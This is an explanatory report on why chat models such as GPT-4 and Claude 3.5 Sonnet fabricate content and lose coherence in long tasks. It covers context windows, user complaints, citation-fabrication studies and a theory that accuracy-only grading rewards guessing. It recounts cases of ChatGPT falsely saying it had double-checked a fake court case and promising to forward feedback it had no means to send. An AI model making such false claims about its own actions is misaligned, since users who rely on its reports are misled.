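# Fabrication and loss of coherence in long tasks: GPT-4, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the models that followed

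## The models, their context windows and the two failures

A large language model is a program that writes text by predicting, one piece at a time, what comes next. Companies train it on a very large body of text and then on human judgements of its answers, so that people can chat with it. From 2023, people used these chat models for long tasks, such as questioning a report over many messages or writing software across a whole afternoon, and encountered two failures. The models presented content as true that was false or had no basis in their sources, which most of the literature calls hallucination and this report calls *fabrication*. They also contradicted, forgot or drifted from instructions, facts and decisions from earlier in the same task, which this report calls *loss of coherence*.

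When OpenAI released GPT-4, it admitted to something close to both fabrication and loss of coherence. The introduction to its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) calls the model "not fully reliable (e.g. can suffer from 'hallucinations')" and adds that it "has a limited context window". A context window is the most text a model can take into account at once, but a model can also lose coherence for reasons other than running out of room. The launch announcement addressed this problem more closely. OpenAI wrote that it was "still improving model quality for long context" and asked customers how the version with the larger context window performed for them.

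OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023, at first to a limited group that included ChatGPT's $20-a-month subscribers (Fortune, 2023). GPT-4 Turbo, which was cheaper and had a far larger context window, followed at OpenAI's developer conference on 6 November 2023 (Crouse, *OpenAI DevDay*, 2023). The earliest dated version of GPT-4o is from 13 May 2024. Anthropic released Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 20 June 2024 and an upgrade on 22 October, according to its *Claude Platform* release notes (2026). The upgrade kept the same name, so a test of "Claude 3.5 Sonnet" may refer to either model. Anthropic retired both on 28 October 2025, and requests to them now return an error.

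### How a chat works

Models read and write text in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. OpenAI estimates that a token is about four characters of English, or three quarters of a word. The ratio varies with the words used. Cook (2025), in *The difference between tokens and words*, ran the five-word sentence "Chuck Mangione plays the flugelhorn" through a tokenizer and got nine tokens, because neither "Mangione" nor "flugelhorn" has a token of its own.

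The context window has to hold everything in a single request: the instructions, the conversation so far, any pasted document and the reply the model has yet to write. The model keeps nothing between requests, so the chat program continues a conversation by resending the whole transcript with every new message.

A short exchange in Anthropic's *Messages examples*, written for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, shows this. The user's greeting is 12 input tokens, and the model answers "Hello!". The user then asks for a description of language models, and this second request is 30 input tokens because it includes the greeting, the first answer and the new question. Developers can even write the model's earlier replies themselves, since the model has no record of its own to compare them with.

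This surprised people who built software on the models. In a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, *Why does the chat completions endpoint not use a session ID?*, a WordPress plugin developer said they had expected OpenAI to "remember" each conversation under an identifier. The companies later offered such storage. With GPT-4 Turbo, OpenAI introduced "persistent and infinitely long threads", which kept the transcript on its servers, but the model's window stayed at its fixed size. When a developer sends only a reference to the previous response, OpenAI still bills all the earlier input tokens in the chain again. Anthropic's service is still stateless by default, but the company's *Using the Messages API* documents a trial feature that holds a conversation for the developer until five minutes after the last request.

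A long transcript eventually outgrows the context window. *A 175-Billion-Parameter Goldfish* (Pike, 2023), written a month before GPT-4, when the usual limit was 4,000 tokens, explains that a simple chat program then leaves out the oldest text, which is normally the instructions. Other programs stop with an error. An answer in the forum thread *Conversations API* describes a setting that lets developers choose between the error and dropping turns.

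Google's *Manage application history* covers two gentler methods, a sliding window that keeps only the last several exchanges and a summary that replaces the older ones. Pike listed two more: repeating a short version of the instructions in every request, and keeping a library of facts that the program fetches when a trigger phrase appears. None of these methods adds room, because the summary, the reminder and the fetched facts all take up tokens in the same window. Pike had also read that summaries get "lossy and weird pretty quickly".

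Replacing old context with a summary so that a session can continue is now called *compaction*. OpenAI can run it automatically once a session passes a set number of tokens. The result is encrypted and not meant for human readers, so a user cannot inspect which information was kept.

### A 5,000-word document in an 8,192-token window

Suppose a user of the original GPT-4 pastes in 150 words of instructions, followed by a 5,000-word plan for renovating a school, and then asks questions about the plan. At three quarters of a word per token, the instructions take 200 tokens and the plan about 6,667. If each question is 60 words (80 tokens) and each answer is 240 words (320 tokens), every exchange adds 400 tokens to the transcript.

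| Exchange | Tokens sent | Tokens with the reply | Room in 8,192 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6,947 | 7,267 | 925 left |
| 2 | 7,347 | 7,667 | 525 left |
| 3 | 7,747 | 8,067 | 125 left |
| 4 | 8,147 | 8,467 | 275 over |

The first instructions are lost at the fourth exchange. The request still fits in the context window, but it leaves only 45 tokens for a 320-token answer. A program that trims the oldest text first must free 275 tokens, so it removes all 200 tokens of instructions and the first 75 of the plan. By the tenth exchange, the plan has lost more than a third of its length. A program that discards whole messages would delete the instructions and the entire plan at the fourth exchange if the user had put both in one opening message.

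These figures are generous because they count only the tokens the answer turns out to need. A program that reserves 1,024 tokens for each reply runs out of room at the second exchange. The advice for GPT-4 in the *Conversations API* thread was to prune the input to about 6,000 tokens, and the plan does not fit within that limit at all. It also would not fit if the text had as high a proportion of rare words as Cook's sentence, since 5,000 words of such text would make 9,000 tokens.

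Resending also cost money. The three exchanges that fit send a total of 22,041 tokens to ask 240 tokens of questions, which comes to 66 cents at GPT-4's launch price of three cents per thousand input tokens. Pike (2023), in *32K of Context in Your Pocket*, calculated that filling the window for one query cost 24 cents with the standard GPT-4 and $1.92 with the version with the larger window.

### Windows and output caps

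| Model | Context window (tokens) | Longest single reply (tokens) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 8,192 | whatever the input leaves free |
| GPT-4-32k (March 2023, limited access) | 32,768 | whatever the input leaves free |
| GPT-4 Turbo (November 2023) | 128,000 | 4,096 |
| GPT-4o (May 2024) | 128,000 | 4,096; 16,384 from the August 2024 version |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June and October 2024) | 200,000 | 4,096; 8,192 from July 2024 |

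The figures for the later OpenAI models come from the company's reference pages, *GPT-4 Turbo* and *GPT-4o*. Anthropic gave the 200,000-token window in its launch post for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and Willison (2024) recorded that the model's output cap doubled on 15 July 2024. Developers had to ask for the longer replies with a special header until 19 August, when Anthropic made them generally available.

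By the arithmetic of the school plan, the conversation that overflowed at the fourth exchange would overflow at the 65th in the 32,768-token window, at the 303rd in 128,000 tokens and at about the 483rd in 200,000. These figures cover only capacity, and a model may use its window badly long before it is full. OpenAI's conversions into pages also need some care, because the implied page length varies. It equated 32,768 tokens with about 50 pages, or about 490 words per page, and 128,000 tokens with more than 300 pages, or at most 320 words per page.

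The maximum length of a reply grew much less than the context window did. GPT-4 Turbo could accept about 96,000 words but return only about 3,000 at a time. A 10,000-word report (about 13,300 tokens) therefore took at least four replies from GPT-4 Turbo, and at least two from Claude 3.5 Sonnet after its output limit doubled. For each continuation, the transcript had to be sent again with the unfinished report in it. The later GPT-4o could in principle have produced the report in one reply, and so could GPT-4-32k if the input left 13,300 tokens of its window free.

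All these limits apply to the API, the paid interface through which other programs send requests to a model. People using a chat app could get less, since whoever runs the app decides how much of the window to pay for. In *GPT-4 Token Limit Reduced?*, another thread on OpenAI's forum, a user asked ChatGPT for a three-sentence summary of a 4,512-token document and got an error about its size, although GPT-4's window should have held nearly twice as much. Some people in the thread suspected a temporary fault. An API customer in the thread also hit a limit of 4,096 tokens on requests to GPT-4, apparently because of an old access key, since a new one gave the full 8,192.

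The FPS Review's *OpenAI Launches GPT-4 Turbo AI Model* put the original GPT-4's limit at around 3,000 words, which also suggests about 4,000 tokens, though it didn't distinguish the app from the API. This is weak evidence for an exact figure, but it is enough to make a ChatGPT user's complaint from 2023 a poor guide to what the model could do with its whole context window.

A product could also cap replies below the model's own limit. When Anthropic raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet's output limit to 8,192 tokens, staff at GitLab, a platform for software developers, noted that their own product allowed only 2,048.

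### Three kinds of fabrication, and loss of coherence

Researchers commonly divide fabrication into two types. In the safety document attached to the GPT-4 report, OpenAI separated "open-domain" hallucination, which is false information about the world, from "closed-domain" hallucination, where the model adds things that are not in the text it was given. *A Roadmap for Tamed Interactions with Large Language Models* (2025) makes the same distinction between factuality and faithfulness problems. Long tasks with tools require a third category, because a model can also give a false account of what it has done. In practice, the three types differ in where a reader has to look to catch the error.

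False facts from memory are errors about the world that a model makes when it answers from its training alone. Asked for research supporting the school's ventilation design, it might cite a journal article that does not exist. *From GPT-3 to GPT-5* (2026), a review of OpenAI's models, gives made-up references as an example, along with wrong dates and events that never happened. The error can be as simple as a wrong surname. OpenAI published a case in which GPT-4 had to complete the name of an American rock singer called Elvis, the son of an actor, and chose Presley instead of Perkins. The reader needs an outside source to catch such an error.

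Readers can identify claims that are unfaithful to a supplied text by checking them against that text alone. For example, a town's renovation plan might give no completion date, while a model's summary of it gives 1 June. An unfaithful claim can still be true. If the summary correctly names the town's mayor, whom the plan never mentions, the model has still added information that was not in the plan. A faithful summary, however, will repeat any mistakes the plan contains.

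Another kind of fabrication is a false claim about the model's own actions or tools. For example, the model writes that it has checked the supplier's website and that the prices are current, in a chat that has no web access. The prices may be right, but the model hasn't checked them. Users can confirm whether a check took place only from a log of what the system ran, not from an encyclopaedia or the plan, and many never see such a log.

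A model loses coherence when its output conflicts with something earlier in the same task. For example, a user sets a spending limit of £40,000, and a few exchanges later the model recommends a heating system at £55,000. Everything in the recommendation may be true, since the heating system may exist and cost exactly that. Both sides of the conflict have to be in the same transcript, so two separate chats that disagree belong under instability, the word *From GPT-3 to GPT-5* uses for a model that answers a question correctly in one wording and wrongly in another.

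Willison, writing for general readers, explained that once a conversation exceeds the context window, the model will "forget" details from the beginning. This may have happened in the renovation chat if the £40,000 budget dropped out of the window with the other instructions at the fourth exchange. Or the budget may still have been in the window and the model failed to follow it. The user often cannot tell which, because a chat app can keep displaying the whole conversation after it has stopped sending the beginning to the model. If the user then asks what the budget was, and the model no longer has the instructions in its window and answers £60,000, that answer is both a loss of coherence and a fabrication.

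## What users reported

Users seldom knew as much about a failing chat as is assumed in the school example. They saw a wrong answer, and most reported it on a forum without saying how long the chat had run, which version of the model had answered or what text the app had sent to it. Their accounts are good evidence that fabrication and loss of coherence both happened in ordinary work, but not of how often, because nobody counted the chats that went well.

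For *Towards Trustworthy AI*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2025) gathered 4,438 Reddit posts and 48,797 comments about seven chatbots, written between November 2022 and June 2025, and had a language model sort the complaints into seven categories of risk. On average across the chatbots, 61.3% of complaints fell into the category for wrong, inconsistent or unreliable output. This figure is a share of complaints, so it doesn't measure how often conversations go wrong. The researchers also collected top-ranking posts, so popular complaints are overrepresented. The category combines invented facts with inconsistent answers, and the label "GPT" covers every version OpenAI released in that period.

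### Forgotten instructions

A poster in the OpenAI forum thread *GPT-4 is getting worse and worse every single update* recalled two waves of complaints. People first called ChatGPT forgetful, which the poster suspected was due to a small context window. Later they called it lazy, and the poster wondered whether the window had become too long, so that GPT-4 could recall a text when asked but "skips over it otherwise". The post is undated, but it mentions the move to 128,000 tokens, which places it after November 2023.

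The "lazy" complaints were often about instructions the model had only just received. Digital Trends' *Here's why people are saying GPT-4 is getting 'lazy'* collected several from that November. Nick Dobos, an app developer, asked ChatGPT to write the game Pong and got code with placeholders and to-do notes in place of working parts. He told it to stop leaving gaps, but it continued. Programs that trim a chat usually drop the oldest text first, so trimming is unlikely to explain why the model didn't follow such recent instructions.

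Users of Claude 3.5 Sonnet described similar trouble in Cursor, a code editor with a built-in chat. In *Cursor Normal Chat is useless in a large code base*, a user accepted the model's suggestion of a software library and asked for one change. The next suggestion didn't work because it didn't take the first message into account. The user had counted 8,650 tokens for the attached file and perhaps 1,000 for the messages, well within the model's 200,000-token window. The user suspected that the editor was cutting the text before the model received it. The problem did not arise in Cursor's long-context mode, which also suggests this.

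The app may have caused the problems described in other threads too. In *Sonnet 3.5, 3.7 really struggle with retaining memory of previous messages*, users of the Pickaxe platform complained about Claude, but another user had no such problem with long files outside the platform. In *Sonnet 3.7 Alzheimer's disease*, a Cursor user wrote that Claude 3.7 Sonnet abandoned a 2,000-line editing job after a single message and offered a generic greeting instead. Someone replied that the editor might summarize or shorten large files. None of these threads includes a record of what the model received, so they don't confirm that the app was the cause.

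### Invented values and broken code

Developers can give a model a list of functions that their program will run when the model supplies the necessary values. *Bug in gpt-4-0125-preview* is a thread about a January 2024 version of GPT-4 Turbo. In it, a developer reported that once the functions and retrieved documents exceeded 4,096 tokens, the model stopped asking users for missing information and made up values instead. The developer concluded that the context window was really 4,096 tokens, not 128,000. Another user had also seen the model produce implausible stories in long contexts, but blamed its limited attention.

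Neither explanation is established. The 4,096 figure matches the model's limit on the length of its replies, not on how much it can read, and the developer posted no comparison of the same request just below and just above the threshold. The model would also have to guess any value the user never supplied, regardless of length.

In *How to senda 4 hour long session with Claude Sonnet 3.5*, a Python programmer described a wasted Saturday in Cursor. Many of the model's changes caused new problems that took five to ten more prompts to fix or undo. A request to add a few columns to a table led to errors about "NFC", then "nfc", then "league_name", then "league". Python raises this kind of error when code looks up a name that isn't there, so parts of the program evidently used different names for the same columns. A second user reported duplicated functions and deleted code that same Saturday,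 and blamed "Cursor or new Sonnet". "New Sonnet" might mean the October 2024 upgrade, but the post doesn't specify. Someone else in the thread found Claude more stable in the browser than in Cursor.

### Invented references

Fabricated sources are the best-documented symptom, because anyone can look up a reference. In the most famous case, *Mata v. Avianca*, a New York lawyer, Steven Schwartz, asked ChatGPT for court decisions to support a passenger's injury claim against an airline. According to Judge P. Kevin Castel's sanctions order (2023), Schwartz's firm cited the invented decisions in a filing of 1 March 2023. After the court demanded copies, the firm filed excerpts on 25 April that ChatGPT had also written.

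The order names only "ChatGPT", not the model. OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March, so the citations in the first filing must have come from an earlier model, but the excerpts filed in April could have come from GPT-4 or an earlier model. *Mata* is therefore poor evidence about GPT-4, though the problem continued after the older models were replaced. By November 2026, courts worldwide had issued more than 2,000 decisions involving AI-fabricated material, according to a database cited in *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026).

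Two studies counted GPT-4's fabrications under known conditions. Walters and Wilder (*Fabrication and errors in the bibliographic citations generated by ChatGPT*, 2023) asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in April 2023 for short literature reviews on 42 topics, such as Stonehenge and Brexit, then searched library catalogues, databases and publishers' sites for all 636 references. Chelli, Descamps and colleagues (*Hallucination Rates and Reference Accuracy of ChatGPT and Bard for Systematic Reviews*, 2024) gave the July 2023 models the inclusion criteria of 11 published reviews on shoulder injuries and asked them to find the trials.

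| Study | Model | References | Fabricated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walters and Wilder | GPT-3.5 | 222 | 55% |
| Walters and Wilder | GPT-4 | 414 | 18% |
| Chelli and colleagues | GPT-3.5 | 139 | 39.6% |
| Chelli and colleagues | GPT-4 | 119 | 28.6% |

In these studies, GPT-4 invented fewer references than its predecessor. Its rates of 18% and 28.6% don't show that it got worse between April and July, because the studies used different tasks and definitions of fabrication. Walters and Wilder called a reference fabricated if they found no work that roughly matched its title and authors, while Chelli and colleagues required two errors among title, first author and year. Chelli and colleagues also tried two wordings of each request and kept whichever produced more references, which may have favoured padded lists.

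In the Walters and Wilder sample, GPT-4 invented 8% of the books and 70% of the book chapters, although there were only 23 chapters. Of its 340 real references, 24% had a substantive error such as a wrong year or page number, so about 62% of all its references were both real and free of such errors. In the shoulder study, only 16 of GPT-4's 119 references appeared in the published reviews it was meant to reproduce.

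GPT-4o made similar mistakes when citing real works. *Influence of Topic Familiarity and Prompt Specificity on Citation Fabrication* (2025) examined 141 genuine citations from the model's literature reviews on mental health and found errors in 36.2% of the DOIs, the permanent codes that identify articles online.

Long chats did not cause these fabrications. Walters and Wilder opened a new chat for every topic, and no paper exceeded 1,400 words, so each exchange fitted easily in the context window. *Comparing AI chat tools and PubMed for medical literature searches* (2026) found that, with newer tools too, fake citations usually started with the first reply, and that further prompts in a short conversation did not change how common they were.

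### Contradictions in long writing

The invented opinions in *Mata* also contradict themselves. One of them, "Varghese", begins as a wrongful-death claim brought by Susan Varghese over the death of George Varghese. It then describes an airline refusing to let Anish Varghese board a flight from Bangkok to New York. The plaintiff files for one type of bankruptcy but is later in another, with no explanation. A second opinion, "Petersen", cites itself as precedent. Castel listed these as examples of the fake decisions' flaws. They are also a rare public record of a chatbot failing to keep a story consistent.

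GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 stopped before finishing a paper, so Walters and Wilder had to type "Please continue", sometimes more than once. They warn that text from later replies may not fit properly with the first part. No paper reached the roughly 2,000 words they had asked for, even though the requested length was still in the context window. GPT-4's papers averaged 1,003 words, and the longest had 1,397.

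### Claims to have done something

When Schwartz asked whether "Varghese" was real, ChatGPT answered that "upon double-checking" it had found that the case "does indeed exist", though it had no way to check. Willison, in *Lawyer cites fake cases invented by ChatGPT, judge is not amused*, suggested that the model had produced a common reply to the question "are you sure?". Schwartz later said the reply confirmed a suspicion that ChatGPT was answering without regard for the truth, but Castel didn't find that account credible.

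Ralph Losey, a lawyer and legal-technology writer, published a GPT-4 example on 31 May 2023, and a trade site reprinted it in June. In Losey (2023), *Either ChatGPT-4 just Hallucinated on me again, or Open AI took away*, the model repeatedly wrote a shorter summary than requested. Losey had previously been able to get a long answer in instalments by typing "continue". When he asked what had gone wrong, ChatGPT replied that "continue" belonged to an earlier version of the system and that OpenAI had probably removed it to streamline the user experience. It twice promised to pass his feedback to "the relevant team".

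The promise is the easiest part to judge, because nothing in the transcript shows a tool for sending messages to OpenAI. The explanation is harder to judge. "Please continue" did work in the first week of April, as Walters and Wilder's papers show, so OpenAI might have changed something by the end of May. But a model has no inside knowledge of its maker's product decisions, and the missed word count can be explained without one, since GPT-4 had also fallen short in all 42 of those papers. Losey suspected that ChatGPT was making it up but had no way to find out.

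### Whether GPT-4 was getting worse

By the summer of 2023, many regular users believed that GPT-4 had gotten worse. OpenAI denied having degraded it, and its vice president of product, Peter Welinder, suggested that people notice more faults as they use a model more. Then *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) appeared to prove the users right. The study, by researchers at Stanford and Berkeley, compared the March and June versions of GPT-4 that OpenAI offered to developers. The original paper reported that GPT-4's accuracy in judging whether each of 500 numbers was prime fell from 97.6% to 2.4% between the two versions. Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time* brought these figures to a wide audience.

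The 500 numbers in the test were all prime, so a model could score 100% by always answering yes, as Narayanan and Kapoor (2023) pointed out in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*. They tested the models on 500 composite numbers, which are not prime, and found that the March GPT-4 almost always guessed "prime" and the June version almost always guessed "composite". They saw a change in the model's usual answer but no evidence of a lost ability. In their view, neither version was really testing the numbers. For example, the March version would list every possible divisor of 19,997 and then state that none of them worked, without doing any division.

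Chen and colleagues balanced the test by adding 500 composite numbers of their own. On this version, GPT-4's score fell from 84.0% to 51.1%, and GPT-3.5's rose from 49.6% to 76.2%. The June GPT-4 answered "composite" for 98.7% of the numbers, and a model that always gives that answer scores 50% on a balanced test. AIwire (2023) had reported these scores by 9 August, three weeks after the first headlines.

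The March result suggests that Narayanan and Kapoor went slightly too far in calling all the models "equally awful". If the March version still got 97.6% of the primes right, its overall score of 84.0% means it also correctly identified about 70% of the composites. The results probably disagree because the studies used different numbers. Chen and colleagues drew theirs from all composites between 1,000 and 20,000, more than half of which are even, whereas Narayanan and Kapoor removed every number with a factor below 30. The March version could apparently identify easy composites but not hard ones.

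Both sides did find one real change. The June GPT-4 did not follow the prompt's instruction to think step by step, and its average answer shrank from 638 characters to about four. Step-by-step working had raised the March version's score from 59.6% to 84.0%, so the June version lost that benefit. Users whose prompts relied on written reasoning had good reason to complain, whether or not the model had lost any ability. But the tests used single short questions, so they did not measure forgetting in long chats.

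The November 2023 complaints included at least one rough experiment. Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton business school, repeated data analyses from July and found that GPT-4 could still identify what to do but "keeps telling me to do the work". Repeating an old task is much better evidence than memory, but Mollick called the test anecdotal, and a single rerun can't distinguish a change in the model from chance or a change in the app.

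Claude users had the same argument in August 2024. The Decoder's *Users claim Claude AI is getting dumber, Anthropic says it's not* describes a popular Reddit post whose writer said that Claude now forgot tasks quickly. Anthropic replied that it had made "no changes to the 3.5 Sonnet model or inference pipeline", in a statement that Willison (2024) recorded on 26 August. Such a denial can't settle whether Claude got worse for users. In 2026, for example, Anthropic traced complaints about later Claude models partly to a product bug that made the models seem forgetful and repetitive. Its staff had at first found the complaints hard to distinguish from ordinary variation, and neither their own use of Claude nor their tests initially reproduced the problem.

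### Telling the causes apart

In March 2023, Jacob Stern, a journalist at The Atlantic, described a test for lost text in an article that Low (2023) reprinted as *The Recall of A Goldfish?*. The user tells ChatGPT their name, pastes in 5,000 words of nonsense and asks for the name. At three quarters of a word per token, it takes about 6,100 words of filler to overflow the original GPT-4's context window and 150,000 to overflow Claude 3.5 Sonnet's. If the model can't give the name after much less filler, the app is probably cutting the text.

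Asking the model to repeat an old instruction word for word is quicker. If it repeats the instruction exactly, the text or a copy of it is still in the context window, and the model failed to use it. A wrong answer is less informative, because a model can also fail to find text that is there.

| Symptom | Possible causes | What the user could observe |
|---|---|---|
| Forgotten instruction | Text cut; text present but unused; changed model or app | Whether the model can repeat the instruction exactly, and whether it obeys the same instruction in a new chat |
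| Invented reference | A guess | Whether the work exists, and whether inventions appear in the first reply of a new chat |
| Invented value or name in code | A guess; text cut or unused | Whether the right value was ever in the chat, and whether the error disappears with a shorter input |
| Contradiction in long writing | Earlier passage cut or unused | How many tokens separate the two passages, and whether the model can quote the first |
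| False claim of an action | A guess | Whether the app shows a search, a file or a sent message |
| General decline | Changed model or app; longer chats; chance | Whether saved prompts, run several times in new chats, now give worse results than before |

Developers had an advantage with the last two rows, since they could keep their own logs and request a dated version of a model. ChatGPT subscribers could do neither, and they could not tell a change in the model from a change in the app.

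### Workarounds

The most common advice was to abandon a long chat. The forum poster who described the two waves of complaints recommended writing an "encapsulated summary" of the current goal, saving it as a custom version of ChatGPT, and using a new conversation for each task. A Cursor user kept a file of notes for the current session and loaded it into a new chat when the answers got worse. This took time, and the user compared reluctance to restart to the sunk-cost fallacy, in which people persist with something because of what they have already put into it.

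Summaries lose more detail as a conversation grows. Stern's example is a program with a 4,000-word window that keeps a 100-word summary of everything older. When the conversation reaches 5,000 words, the summary covers the first 1,100. At 10,000 words, a summary of the same length covers the first 6,100 and leaves out most of the detail.

A model can also fail to apply a rule that its summary preserved. In *Context Loss and How to Prevent It* (2025), a programmer had Claude record a coding convention in the project's instruction file. Claude did so correctly but kept writing the remaining files in the old style. The programmer's remedies were to restate the rule when work resumed, make checking it a separate task, and search the finished code for violations.

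Some users tried to keep unnecessary text out of the context window. The forum member who blamed GPT-4 Turbo's attention had the model run a small program that stored only the necessary parts of a long text and looked them up as needed. When an answer was unfinished, people typed "continue". This produced more text, but in Walters and Wilder's experience the later replies added references only about 20% of the time. Invented references could appear in a new chat as easily as in an old one, so users had to look up each work themselves rather than ask the chatbot whether it was real.

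## Why language models make things up

Invented references need a cause other than long chats, and the most prominent theory blames training. Three researchers at OpenAI and Santosh Vempala of Georgia Tech published it in September 2025 in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025). The paper attributes fabrication to two stages of training. In pretraining, a model learns to predict the text of a very large corpus, and a model that does this well will also produce some falsehoods. Post-training then turns the predictor into a chatbot, and developers measure their progress with tests that reward guessing. In April 2026, Nature published a revised version with new experiments, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026).

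### From writing statements to judging them

Models do repeat mistakes from their training text, but Kalai and colleagues show that errors would arise even if that text contained none. Their proof has to link errors to good prediction, because some models that predict poorly never make errors. A model that always answers "I don't know" states no falsehoods, and neither does one that only recites documents from its error-free training text, but both are bad at predicting new text.

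The link is a simpler task, a test that the researchers call Is-It-Valid. Half of its statements come from the same source as the training text and are true. The other half are a random draw from all the plausible false statements. A language model assigns a probability to any statement, so it can take this test without further training. It accepts a statement if the probability is above 1/E, where E is the number of plausible false statements, and rejects it otherwise. The researchers then prove that

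error rate ≥ 2 × misjudgement rate − V/E − δ

The error rate is how often the model's own statements are false, and the misjudgement rate is how often it gets the test wrong. V is the number of valid statements and E is the number of false ones. E is usually far larger, so V/E is small. The last term, δ, measures how badly calibrated the model is.

The factor of two follows from considering the two ways a model can fail the test. The first is to accept a false statement. The test presents each false statement with probability 1/(2E), but the model generates the ones it accepts with probability above 1/E, which is more than twice as often. The second is to reject true statements. If the model is calibrated, statements below the threshold make up the same share of its output as they do of real text. Each true statement below the threshold has a probability of at most 1/E, and there are only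 V of them, so together they account for at most V/E of the model's output. The rest of its output below the threshold must be false.

For example, suppose a model must state the birthday of someone it has never read about, and it gives all 365 dates the same probability. There are 364 wrong dates, so the threshold is 1/364. Each date's probability is 1/365, just below the threshold, so the model rejects them all, including the true one. This gives a misjudgement rate of 50%. With δ at zero, the bound is 2 × 0.5 − 1/364, or 99.7%. The model's actual error rate is 364/365, which is also 99.7%.

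δ is the gap between the share of the model's own output that falls above the threshold and the share of real text that does. The researchers compare a model with no gap to a weather forecaster whose average prediction of rain matches how often it rains. Pretraining pushes δ towards zero because, while a gap remains, scaling all the probabilities above the threshold up or down would improve the model's predictions. If the model is flexible enough to make that change and hasn't, training has not finished. The model that always answers "I don't know" escapes the bound because its whole output is a phrase that makes up almost none of real text, so its δ is close to 1.

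The same reasoning explains why models rarely misspell words. Spelling follows patterns, so a model can learn to tell correct spellings from incorrect ones. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a blog post about the paper, compares this with sorting photos of pets. A program can learn to tell cats from dogs, but it couldn't work out an animal's birthday from a photo, however much it was trained.

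### Facts that appear only once

Kalai and colleagues can also estimate how many errors to expect on arbitrary facts such as birthdays. They use the *singleton rate*, the number of questions answered exactly once in the training data divided by the number of training examples.

Suppose the training text contains 100 million statements of people's birthdays. Of these, 80 million are about well-known people who are each mentioned many times, and 20 million are about people who appear once, perhaps in an obituary. The singleton rate is 20%, and the researchers would expect a pretrained model to get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

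The model may have memorized the birthdays of the 20 million people mentioned only once, so its errors need not fall on them. The number of people mentioned once matters because it indicates how many are missing from the text. This relies on Alan Turing's estimate that the chance of the next observation being new is approximately the share of observations in a sample that occurred only once. If people ask about birthdays in the same proportions as the text mentions them, about 20 in every 100 questions will concern someone who is not in the text, and a guess about that person's birthday is right once in 365 times.

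The full theorem subtracts corrections for the number of possible dates and the size of the sample. For 100 million statements and a perfectly calibrated model, it gives an error rate of at least 18.0%, and it shows that some calibrated model can achieve about 20.1%. With only 1,000 statements, the corrections would be larger than the singleton rate, and the theorem would give no minimum above zero.

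Some evidence fits this result. Country capitals appear many times in any large corpus, and models rarely get them wrong. Kalai and colleagues also cite experiments by Miao and Kearns that largely corroborate the relationship between singletons, calibration and fabrication. But the result depends on idealized conditions, including that each fact has one correct answer unrelated to all the others. *Innovation* (2026), a theoretical paper, examines an earlier version by Kalai and Vempala. One form of their bound became uninformative once the corpus passed a certain size, and they needed an extra assumption about probabilities to remove that dependence. The 20% is therefore a prediction for a simplified setting, and nobody has measured GPT-4's singleton rate for comparison.

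The theory explains invented references less well. Publishers and authors advertise their work, so most books and articles appear in many places, such as personal web pages, CVs and other papers' reference lists. Their singleton rate should be low, yet GPT-4 invented 18% of its references in Walters and Wilder's study. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge this problem. Their bound is only a minimum error rate, so a higher rate doesn't contradict it, but something else has to explain the excess. They suggest that a neural network stores titles less well than a database does.

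Rarity may also help explain Walters and Wilder's results. GPT-4 invented book chapters far more often than books, and other works probably mention a typical chapter less often than a typical book. This is weak evidence at most, because the sample included very few chapters.

Errors caused by an unsuitable model are easier to see in simpler cases. Language models of the 1980s and 1990s often predicted each word from only the previous two. After "completely out of", such a model has no basis for choosing between "her mind" and "his mind", because the "she" or "he" that determines the answer came earlier. If the two cases are equally common, the model must be wrong at least half the time.

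Letter counting is a modern example. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", and in ten trials it answered 2 or 3 instead of 1. The model receives the word as a few tokens rather than as letters. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model that works through a problem at length before answering, spelled the word out and counted correctly. The question contained all the information needed to answer it, so V3 failed because it lacked a suitable method.

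### GPT-4's calibration before and after post-training

OpenAI had already measured calibration in its GPT-4 report by comparing the model's confidence in its answers to multiple-choice questions with how often those answers were right. Confidence and accuracy differed by an average of 0.7 percentage points before post-training and 7.4 points afterwards.

The theory doesn't support the conclusion that post-training made GPT-4 fabricate more. A calibrated pretrained model must make errors, so a model that stops making them must become less calibrated in the theorem's sense. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, a talk with the same title as the paper, Vempala (2025) describes post-training as reducing both hallucination and calibration. A model could also lose calibration by becoming overconfident, which would be bad for users. The size of the gap alone doesn't show which of these happened.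 The plausible responses were A, B, C and D, so the charts don't show how GPT-4 behaved when it could decline to answer.

The charts support the first half of the theory, since they show that pretraining produced a well-calibrated GPT-4. They don't test the bound, because four-option questions are very different from requests for a birthday or a journal article.

### Grading that rewards a guess

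A model does not have to keep the errors of pretraining. Kalai and colleagues point out that a database of questions and answers, combined with a calculator, would never fabricate if it answered "I don't know" to everything else. Post-training could in principle move a chatbot in that direction. They argue that it hasn't gone further because most tests of language models give one point for a correct answer and zero for anything else, including *abstention* (declining to answer or saying "I don't know").

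Under this grading, a model that is 30% sure of an answer earns 0.3 points on average by guessing and nothing by abstaining, so it should guess. The same is true if it is only 1% sure. Over 100 questions, guessing at 30% confidence adds about 30 points to the model's score and produces about 70 false statements, which carry no penalty.

The researchers propose telling the model to answer only if its confidence is above a threshold t, and deducting t/(1−t) points for each wrong answer. With t = 0.75, the penalty is 0.75/0.25, or 3 points. (The 2025 paper misprints it as 2.) A guess at 30% confidence has an expected score of 0.3 × 1 − 0.7 × 3 = −1.8, so the model should abstain. At exactly 75% confidence, the expected gain of 0.75 and the expected loss of 0.25 × 3 cancel out.

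| Threshold t | Penalty for an error | Expected score of a guess at 30% confidence | At 80% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (usual grading) | 0 | 0.30 | 0.80 |
| 0.5 | 1 | −0.40 | 0.60 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −1.80 | 0.20 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −6.00 | −1.00 |

An abstention scores zero in every row. The researchers want each question to state its own penalty for a wrong answer, because a wrong elevator capacity is more dangerous than a wrong acronym.

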